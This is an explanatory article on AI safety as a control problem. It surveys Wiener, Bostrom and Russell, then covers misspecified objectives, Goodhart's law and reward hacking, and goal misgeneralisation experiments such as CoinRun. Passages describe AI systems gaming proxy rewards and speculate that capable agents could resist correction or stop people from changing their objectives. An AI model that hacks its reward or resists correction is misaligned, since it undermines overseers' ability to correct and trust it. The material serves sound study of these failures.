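# AI safety as a control problem: misspecified objectives in opaque learning systems

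## The control problem and the systems it is about

In artificial intelligence (AI), the control problem is how to get a machine that acts on its own to do what the people responsible for it want, and how to correct it when it does not. For example, the algorithms that fill social media feeds are typically designed to maximise clicks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that such an algorithm will not only match posts to people's tastes but also learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He infers this from the algorithm's objective and reports no measurements. He cites a magazine article he co-wrote, and says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

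Some writers see the pattern in this example throughout AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. People give a learning system an objective that differs from what they want, such as clicks when they want a feed worth reading. They cannot see inside the system well enough to notice what it has learned to do, so they lose control of it. On this view, the same failure explains both the harms AI systems cause now and the much larger dangers people fear from more capable systems. The idea is older than nearly all of the technology people now apply it to.

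### Wiener, Bostrom and Russell

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a December 1959 lecture that he published as an article, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

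His counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines scored each possible move with a fixed formula, which weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and played the move with the highest score. A learning machine periodically reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weighting of those factors went best with winning, and played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. Anyone could still unplug the program, but its programmer could no longer foresee its play, and Wiener worried about the same loss of foresight outside games.

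Wiener thought that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner can switch off the line at any time, but he does not know that he should. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles and motor nerves cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his own limbs. In a grimmer example, armies would have to train a machine for nuclear war on war games. If the rules for victory in the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

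These cases lead to a conditional warning. If people use a machine that works too fast for them to gather the facts and intervene, they must make certain before they start it that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This warning already contains both parts of the later framing, a wrong purpose and slow human understanding. Either problem alone does little damage, as when the owner notices a wrong purpose within a day.

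The best-known version of the control problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that far exceeds human minds in almost every field, and he defines the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists this among many rival definitions. Bostrom explains the control problem using the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal asks an agent to act for her, but the agent has his own interests and knows things she does not. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of hiring someone to find you a house. You cannot tell how many houses he looked at or how hard he bargained, and he wants his fee and will never have to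 live there.

In a project to build a superintelligence, the sponsors must get the engineers to do what the sponsors want, and the engineers must get the machine to do what the engineers want. The first problem is hard in ordinary ways, and Bostrom uses "the control problem" only for the second. He held that the engineers would have to solve it before the machine became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over anyone who tried to restrain it.

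The comparison with a hired agent captures the gap in information, but it is misleading about motive. As Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. (He also warns that "agent" in AI means anything that perceives and acts, whether or not it acts on someone's behalf.) If a machine works against its makers, the conflict must have come from something in how they built it.

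Some early readers of the book doubted that the control problem was special. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post, quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who called it an engineering problem. He argued that if people dislike what an AI decides, they will change its algorithms, and that the whole world will be watching. People do correct most machines this way, but it works when somebody notices the fault in time, which the owner of Wiener's bottle factory fails to do.

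Bostrom's definition limits the control problem to superintelligence, which excludes a click-maximising feed. The definitions in Yampolskiy's collection disagree on this point. Several cover only machines more intelligent and more powerful than human beings, while another requires AI systems to behave "broadly in line with what their human operators intend", a test that a spam filter could fail. A single framing for present and future systems needs this wider definition, which sets no threshold of intelligence.

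Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traced the problem to how his own field defines success. AI researchers count a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Under what he calls the standard model, people give the machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. For instance, a route-finding program receives a goal and a cost for each step, then finds the sequence of steps that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. Russell sees the same pattern in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics, and grants that it has been very successful.

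He calls it a mistake all the same. The definition suits human beings, whose objectives are their own. A machine that fits it will pursue whatever somebody wrote down, and outside the laboratory, or an artificial setting such as a Go board, there is very little chance that anyone will write down what people want completely and correctly. Catastrophe on this account requires no machine consciousness. A highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are enough. (His remedy is a machine that treats the objective as uncertain and learns about it from human behaviour.)

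Russell's argument hardly depends on opacity. The machine he describes could do damage even if its makers could read every line of its code, because they gave it the wrong objective. The framing that combines wrong objectives with opaque learners therefore owes more to Wiener, and it depends on the fact that people now write little of an AI system by hand.

### How people make a learning system

Programmers used to write expert systems line by line to compute answers to well-defined problems. For a learning system, they write a structure with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that adjusts them. A neural network is one such structure, loosely modelled on the brain. Its parameters are mostly the strengths of connections between simple units, and a large language model has billions of them or more. The parameters start out more or less random, so the network's first outputs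 are useless.

The adjusting procedure needs a measure of better and worse. This is the objective function, a formula that turns performance into a single number. Researchers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. In supervised learning the system sees examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs with the names of what they show. If x is an example, y its right answer, θ the whole set of parameters and f(x; θ) the network's output, the loss is

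L(θ) = the average, over all examples, of the error between f(x; θ) and y.

Training then repeats one step many times. A program calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and η sets the step size. Training a language model begins the same way, with the next word of a text as the right answer, so ordinary writing supplies the examples and nobody has to label them.

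Reinforcement learning does without right answers. The system acts and receives rewards, and training shifts the parameters towards behaviour with a higher expected total,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a game such as Go the reward is easy to write: 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

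No one can write such a formula for a helpful answer to a question about a lease. Developers of chat systems therefore often get the reward from human ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. A common rule takes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to be

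σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead for A gives a figure close to 1. The developers then train the chat model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

This complicates Russell's picture, in which people write the objective down. In the rating method, developers write instructions for raters, and a network called the reward model learns the objective from the raters' choices. The model's prediction of which answer a rater would pick is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one people care about. The rater's choice is also a proxy, for what the developers wanted.

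Set beside the checkers machine, a chat model shows how the division of labour has moved.

| | Wiener's checkers learner | A chat model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People write | The rules, the list of factors, the criterion of winning, the reweighting procedure | The layout of the network, the training procedure, the loss, the instructions to raters |
| People collect | Records of past games | Text, and raters' choices between answers |
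| The system learns | One weight for each factor | All the parameters of the chat model and of the reward model |

Each weight in the checkers learner belonged to a named factor, so a programmer could see that the machine gave mobility more weight than captures. A large network's parameters can also be printed out, but they have no such labels. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) remark in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* that even a fully proficient technician would be reluctant to follow how a neural network arrives at its outputs. The obscurity Wiener described came mostly from the machine's speed, and a patient reader could have cleared it up afterwards, but time alone may not be enough to understand a large network. A good score also doesn't establish what the system will do later, because training only favours parameters that did well on the situations it included.

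### Other problems with the same name

Engineers have a much older meaning for "control". *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means to control technology, starts with feedback control in a thermostat, which acts to return a room to a set temperature whenever the temperature changes. Lecture slides from LTH (2012), the engineering faculty of Lund University, describe the same approach in chemical plants and autopilots. Some control engineers have claimed the AI problem for their field. In a president's message titled "The Control Problem" in the IEEE Control Systems Magazine (2017), Chong described it as a problem of "controlling controllers", in principle not very different from those in the textbooks.

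Control theory requires a known system and sufficient feedback, which AI developers often lack. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, conclude that engineers cannot design controls that limit a system's failures when its context changes or nobody has bounded what it may do. A fuel injector meets these requirements, but a chat model that answers any question from anyone does not.

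Zerilli and colleagues use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people supervising a reliable machine to become complacent, rely on it too much or defer to it. They take the classic statement of the problem from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and that operators lose skills they no longer practise. The problem arises with machines that are very good but imperfect, because people stay alert around a machine that fails often. One of their examples is a system in Washington, D.C., that was used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. People had long assumed that somebody had rigorously validated it.

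In cases like these, the machine may have exactly the objective its owners intended. The two problems overlap wherever safety depends on a person checking the machine, because a supervisor who has stopped looking will miss signs of a wrong objective as well as any other fault.

"AI control" also refers to a newer research programme, associated with Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), on how to limit the damage an AI model could do if its developers cannot trust it.

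### Near-term and long-term

People who work on AI safety often divide their concerns into "near-term" ones, usually the harms of present systems, and "long-term" ones, usually the dangers of much more capable systems. These labels combine several distinctions that don't always coincide. Yampolskiy counts fairness, accountability and transparency among the problems of controlling narrow AI, but focuses his paper on self-improving superintelligence, reasoning that whoever solves the hardest case can handle the easier ones.

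Russell has written about the control problem in both existing and future systems. In *If We Succeed*, he lists cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation and bias as concerns about present AI, leaves them to other contributors to the same volume, and turns to future general-purpose systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he illustrates the failure of the standard model with social media feeds, which people were already using.

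## What a misspecified objective is

Suppose the owners of a social media feed want it to be both engaging and accurate, but train it only to win clicks. The cost of their mistake is the difference between the feed they could have had and the feed they get. To write this down, let a policy be a complete rule for what a system does in every situation. U(π) is how good policy π is, all things considered, for the people responsible for the system, and R(π) is its score on the objective they stated. If π_U is the policy with the highest U and π_R the policy with the highest R, then

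loss = U(π_U) − U(π_R).

Both terms are in U, since people have to live with the outcome whatever the score was. The loss is never negative, because no policy beats π_U on U. It is zero whenever the same policy is best for both, even if U and R rank all the other policies differently. An objective is misspecified when the loss is above zero. (The formula assumes that there is one U to measure against, although people often disagree about what it should be.)

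Suppose the feed has ten units of effort to split between clicks, x, and accuracy, y. Extra effort on either helps less and less, so let the true objective be U = √x + √y. The stated objective, R = √x, leaves out accuracy.

| Split (x, y) | Stated objective R | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (5, 5) | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The best split for U is (5, 5) and the best for R is (10, 0), so the loss in U is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. Training for clicks improves the feed between (1, 9) and (5, 5), because too little effort had been going into clicks. Beyond (5, 5) it makes the feed worse, slowly at first. Moving the four units from 5 to 9 lowers U by 0.47 in total, and moving the last unit lowers it by another 0.84. R rises the whole time and shows nothing unusual at the turning point, so a developer who watches only R will miss it.

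A roughly right objective does much better. If the owners had given accuracy half its proper weight, so that R = √x + ½√y, the best split for R would have been (8, 2), with a U of 4.24 and a loss of 0.23.

### Goodhart's law and extreme values

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective and raise their ratings. The law's usual wording is a little too strong for the feed example, where clicks are a good target up to five units of effort. The feed example supports the narrower lesson that a proxy can help at first but do harm as stronger optimisation brings the system closer to the highest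 possible score.

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the feed, accuracy goes to zero. Moving effort from accuracy to clicks always raises R, so the system keeps moving it until no effort goes to accuracy.

The word "often" is needed because the outcome depends on how accuracy and clicks are related. Accuracy falls to zero here because it competes with clicks for the same ten units. If accuracy drew on a separate budget, R would be the same at every level of accuracy, and training might leave accuracy at any level. If accurate posts attracted more clicks, the system would raise accuracy to increase clicks. The danger is greatest when the objective omits something people care about that has to be traded against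 something the objective includes.

### When an incomplete objective does serious damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how bad this competition can get. In its model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but the attributes draw on a shared budget, so beyond some point nobody can raise one without lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor. A robot receives an objective that rewards more of some attributes and omits the rest. It then improves its score step by step towards the highest the budget allows.

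Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles anywhere, it settles with every unmentioned attribute at its floor. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. That would raise the score, so the robot would not have settled. They call this result unsurprising and say it may not even be bad, since people might be able to tolerate the unmentioned attributes at their floors.

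They also give two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which sufficiently strong diminishing returns can guarantee. Second, at least one attribute left out of the objective must have a low enough floor. Then, for any level of utility, there is a floor deep enough that full optimisation ends at or below that level. This holds whichever attributes people include, as long as they leave something out, and whatever route the robot takes. In the worked example, the harm is limited because the feed's accuracy cannot fall below zero, which keeps U at 3.16 or above.

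Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a hypothetical feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility, U, is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. As the system optimises this objective, utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can drop below zero, utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. Fully optimising only two attributes gives those about 7.07 each and the others zero, for a total of about 14.1.

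In the same model, there are two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any increase in its score benefits people, provided they have valued the mentioned attributes correctly. This is hard to arrange because nobody has listed the attributes that must stay fixed. Alternatively, people can keep changing the objective. They mention the attributes where a little more effort is currently worth most to them, let the robot improve those for a while, and then choose again. In the worked example, they would train for clicks from (1, 9) and stop at (5, 5), where another unit of effort is worth the same on either attribute.

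The guarantee for this second remedy holds only if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can react. The speed condition resembles Wiener's 1960 warning about machines too fast for anyone to interrupt. People must also remain able to change the objective, which a capable system might prevent.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The loss compares only the best policies for U and R, but training seldom finds the best policy for anything. Skalse and colleagues therefore asked for more from a proxy. They call two reward functions hackable if there are any two policies, π and π′, for which

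J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, a higher score on the proxy never comes with a worse result, whatever path training takes.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom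 (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the kitchen.

In that last case the loss is zero, since cleaning all three rooms is best under both objectives. But a robot with time for only some of the rooms might still skip the kitchen to clean the other two.

Safe proxies become much rarer once the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, the owner values each room at 1 and the proxy ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. Cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner, so the pair is now hackable.

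Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. When two such sums rank policies differently, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and including random policies makes every small change possible. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score near the top of the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because small changes are possible among them too.

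If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, there is a safe proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor scores every policy equally, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the original statement of the result. With only two policies, for instance, the visit counts always lie on a line. A proxy can then only copy the true ranking, reverse it, which is unsafe, or score both policies equally.

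A reward can be hackable without any system ever hacking it, and Skalse and colleagues say that their definition of an unhackable reward is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's reward fails the definition because the robot could solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, though no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also describe experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which handwritten proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

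*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). Under this definition, a proxy is hackable only if it meets two conditions. It must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training, and the policy that scores best on it must earn less true reward than the reference policy. With (1, 9) as the reference, which earns a true reward of 4.00, the feed trained only for clicks earns 3.16 and so meets the second condition. The feed that gives accuracy half weight earns 4.24 and does not, though both proxies are hackable under the stricter definition.

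### Three mistakes about objectives, and some failures that resemble them

The feed's owners wanted accuracy but left it out of the objective, and a colleague who read the formula might have caught the omission. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory wrote the objective he had in mind, maximum production, but misjudged its consequences. Only a forecast of the unsaleable bottles, not another reading of the formula, could have changed his mind. Both mistakes produce a loss in U, because U depends on consequences, but people need different checks to find them.

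People are also wrong to assume that a system has acquired the objective they trained it on. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs. Even if all the labels were correct, the model may fail when the background changes, because it has learned to associate foliage with insects.

Call the policy that training actually produces π_T. The total shortfall then has two parts:

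U(π_U) − U(π_T) = [U(π_U) − U(π_R)] + [U(π_R) − U(π_T)].

The left part is the loss from misspecification, and the right part is a training gap, the difference between the best policy for R and the policy that training found. The training gap can be negative. If training for clicks stops at (5, 5), the loss from misspecification is 1.31, the training gap is −1.31 and the total is zero. The objective is still wrong, but it does no harm yet. Good results from a system are therefore weak evidence that its objective is right, since better training may expose the fault.

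Some other failures look much like a misspecified objective from outside. A software bug makes the code depart from the formula its programmers chose, for example by subtracting a reward they meant to add. Correcting the code fixes the bug, but an objective can be misspecified even when the code is correct. Too little data gives a system a poor estimate of what may be a sound objective, and more examples of the same kind improve that estimate. More click records would only make the feed better at getting clicks. The insect model fails when its inputs differ from its training data, while the feed goes wrong on the same kinds of posts and readers it was trained on.

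These distinctions are less clear in a chat model trained on ratings. If raters compare too few answers, the reward model will have too little data and will be wrong in places, so the chat model will train on a misspecified objective. Maier and colleagues go further and treat any finite sample of data as a source of misspecification, because it specifies the objective for only some possible inputs.

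Misuse is easier to separate from a misspecified objective. If a person asks a system for a convincing fraud and gets one, the system has done what he wanted. The loss is zero when measured by his U, and the harm falls on somebody else. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell classes automated surveillance, automated persuasion and autonomous weapons as misuse, and says in a note that they deserve serious study but are not his subject.

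### Does misspecification call for a limit on optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that misspecification is inevitable in general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise these systems. Training requires an explicit mathematical function, but human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unsettled. Learning the reward from human ratings does not solve the problem, because the reward model is itself an imperfect product of training.

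Maier and colleagues add that training never fully achieves even the stated objective. A network of limited size cannot represent every function, the data are finite, and training stops short of the best possible parameters. (They treat each of these errors as a cost that cannot be negative. That is wrong for the last one, since stopping before the best score on the training data can improve performance on new data, which is one reason developers do it.)

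For an assistant that answers questions on any subject, it's hard to deny that R and U differ somewhere. But a difference can leave performance on the true goal unchanged, as the cleaning robot shows, or reduce it only slightly. Maier and colleagues say that the shortfall on the true goal "can a priori be arbitrarily large". This means only that their assumptions don't rule out a large shortfall.

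The argument that a difference between the proxy and the true objective can be dangerous relies on recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025). Suppose each candidate system has a true value G and a proxy score M, and let ξ = M − G be the error in the score. Developers keep only the candidates with the highest M. A candidate may be selected because its G is high or because its ξ is large, and which is more likely depends on how common extreme values of each are. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme errors, the top candidates are good, and further optimisation keeps increasing G. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case G falls without limit.

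Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow along the many dimensions that the proxy does not constrain. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of probability distributions. They say nobody can find out in advance which case applies, since nobody can write G down. If so, the frequency of extreme errors is unknown, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that they are common.

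Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more exact case for the danger. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In their account, an agent that knows little is fairly safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between those two cases.

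They prove that to avoid catastrophe the stated objective must contain a certain amount of information about the true one, measured in bits:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. In a complicated world p is tiny because most particular outcomes are unattainable, so the objective must identify a vast number of safe alternatives. For a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest perhaps a terabyte of information for each outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. They offer these figures as illustrations and did not measure them.

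The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second version groups similar outcomes and gives each group a single value, and the paper argues that the requirement would still be enormous. But values remain independent between groups, and human preferences are surely more regular than that.

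On these assumptions, limiting the agent's capability helps. Marklund and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, an agent that optimises its objective only moderately can do better than an ignorant system, even if the objective contains very little information. The theorem covers only objectives that people fix before the agent learns about its environment, so they list continually updating the objective as another remedy. They leave open how far the theorem applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with frozen parameters. Such systems do not explicitly maximise anything in use.

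Misspecification alone does not show that a limit is needed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get guaranteed improvement from an objective that is incomplete at every moment, as long as people keep revising it. Maier and colleagues propose stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. But the uncertainty they stress makes such limits hard to set, because if we don't know where the harm begins, we can't tell whether a given limit comes before it.

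Developers could choose when to stop training without knowing exactly when further optimisation would start to reduce the true reward, but they would need some idea of how wrong their objective could be. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rule that stops training early, given a bound on how far the proxy can diverge from the true reward. In their simulated environments, the rule prevented overoptimisation every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

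People also don't need to locate the turning point in advance if they can recognise it when they reach it. The owners of the feed could check its accuracy every week and stop training once the extra clicks were no longer worth the errors. They would need good monitoring and the power to stop, but with both, a limit set in advance might only lose them useful clicks. Such a limit is worthwhile when people cannot see the damage, or see it only when it is too late to undo. Maier and colleagues believe that general-purpose systems will put people in this position, because capable agents would learn to resist correction and the loss of control would be irreversible. Their case for a limit depends much more on that prediction than on the fact that objectives are imperfect.

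## Learned goals that cannot be inspected

The owners of a feed can stop training in time only if they know what it has learned to do, and they can learn only part of that from its results so far. Even when people write exactly the objective they want, a system may learn something else that earns the same score in every training situation.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which matches what its programmers want. But all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red, so an agent that heads for red things gets as much reward as one that heads for doors.

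| What the agent reaches | Reward if the goal is a door | Reward if the goal is something red |
|---|---|---|
| A red door, as in training | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door, in a new maze | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door, in a new maze | 0 | 1 |

More training on red doors will not settle which goal the agent learns, because training changes the parameters only in response to the scores the agent gets. Let R and R′ be two reward functions. If

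R(τ) = R′(τ) for every run τ that occurs in training,

then R and R′ produce the same changes at every step. The programmers could have rewarded the agent for reaching red things and ended up with the same agent.

What the agent learns then depends on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters, and on its inductive biases. These are the tendencies of a given kind of network and training method to find some patterns before others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a system staying competent in a new situation but pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, even though all the feedback it got in training was correct.

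An agent can do worse by competently pursuing the wrong goal than by acting incompetently, as one experiment shows. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it learned to follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle to follow it and kept losing points. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

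### CoinRun

The first experiments to demonstrate this in trained systems used small networks playing simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the level and gives the only reward, worth 10. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random spot the agent could reach.

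The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened across repeated training runs with different random starts.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is pursuing the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

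Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and randomizing more levels helped further. The reward function was the same in all these runs, so the difference came from the training levels. People therefore specify a goal through the situations they train an agent on as well as through the reward function.

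Adding training examples that separate the intended goal from other goals works only if someone has noticed the ambiguity, and a few such examples are not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

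In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour had mattered more than shape, though nothing in training, including the reward, favoured either. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether one wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold for a goal to misgeneralise. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak, since almost every real task meets them. They also say the conditions are not sufficient, because a system that meets both may still learn the intended goal. They expect it to learn a proxy instead when the proxy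 is simpler to recognise or occurs more often than the reward.

These early results show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. Researchers built most of the examples to produce the failure. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) observe in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that the known cases came mainly from accidental correlations in small environments.

Shah and colleagues did find a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten worked examples in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then computes an expression. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was. It had picked up a rule of always asking at least one question, which fitted all ten examples. The mistake is harmless, and the rule came from the prompt rather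 than from training, but the mistake has the same structure as the one in CoinRun.

### Two ways for a goal to go wrong

Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem of giving a system the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the objective function and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the match between the goal the system learns and the objective function. The feed trained for clicks fails on outer alignment because clicks were the wrong thing to reward. In CoinRun, the programmers were correct to reward the agent for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the right instead, which is a failure of inner alignment.

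The total shortfall also has a different source in each failure. For the CoinRun agent on the test levels, it comes entirely from the training gap. Misspecification adds no loss there, since the best policy for the reward is also best for the programmers. If training has fitted a feed perfectly to clicks, the training gap is zero and the whole shortfall comes from misspecification.

Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a misspecified objective scores well while doing something unintended, whereas a system that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on. If developers kept computing the reward after release, they would see the CoinRun agent's score drop and the feed's score keep rising. Often they can't compute it. Most people who use a chat model, for example, never rate its answers, so developers have no score to track.

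Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment more narrowly than this comparison suggests. They apply the term only to systems that are themselves optimisers, which search internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that rank highly on a stored objective. A chess program does this, and a trained network might learn to do it if searching helped it score well. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. We can observe that the CoinRun agent runs past the coin without knowing whether it searches internally, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

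The framing of AI safety as a control problem starts from people giving a system an objective that differs from what they want. CoinRun creates a difficulty for this framing because people gave the agent the right objective. A defender could stretch the word "objective" to include the training situations, much as Maier and colleagues count any finite sample of data as a source of misspecification. But then nearly every mistake in a new situation would count as a misspecified objective. It seems better to treat a wrong objective and a wrongly learned goal as separate faults, because they need different repairs. Rewriting the reward would not have helped the CoinRun agent, and a feed trained to maximize clicks would still do so if it were trained on more varied posts.

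### What makes a system opaque

A system is opaque if people cannot reliably tell from its code, parameters or explanations why it acts as it does. In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret, the people affected may not know how to read code, or the trained model may be too large and complex for even experts with full access to follow. Disclosure can fix secrecy and teaching can fix a lack of expertise, but neither removes complexity, which is the source of opacity that the framing of AI safety as a control problem depends on.

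Langosco and colleagues could not tell from the CoinRun agent's parameters whether it had learned to run right or to run to the wall at the end of the level. They are experts who trained the agent themselves and published their code, so the problem was not secrecy or lack of knowledge. Both goals were consistent with everything the agent had done, so they built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

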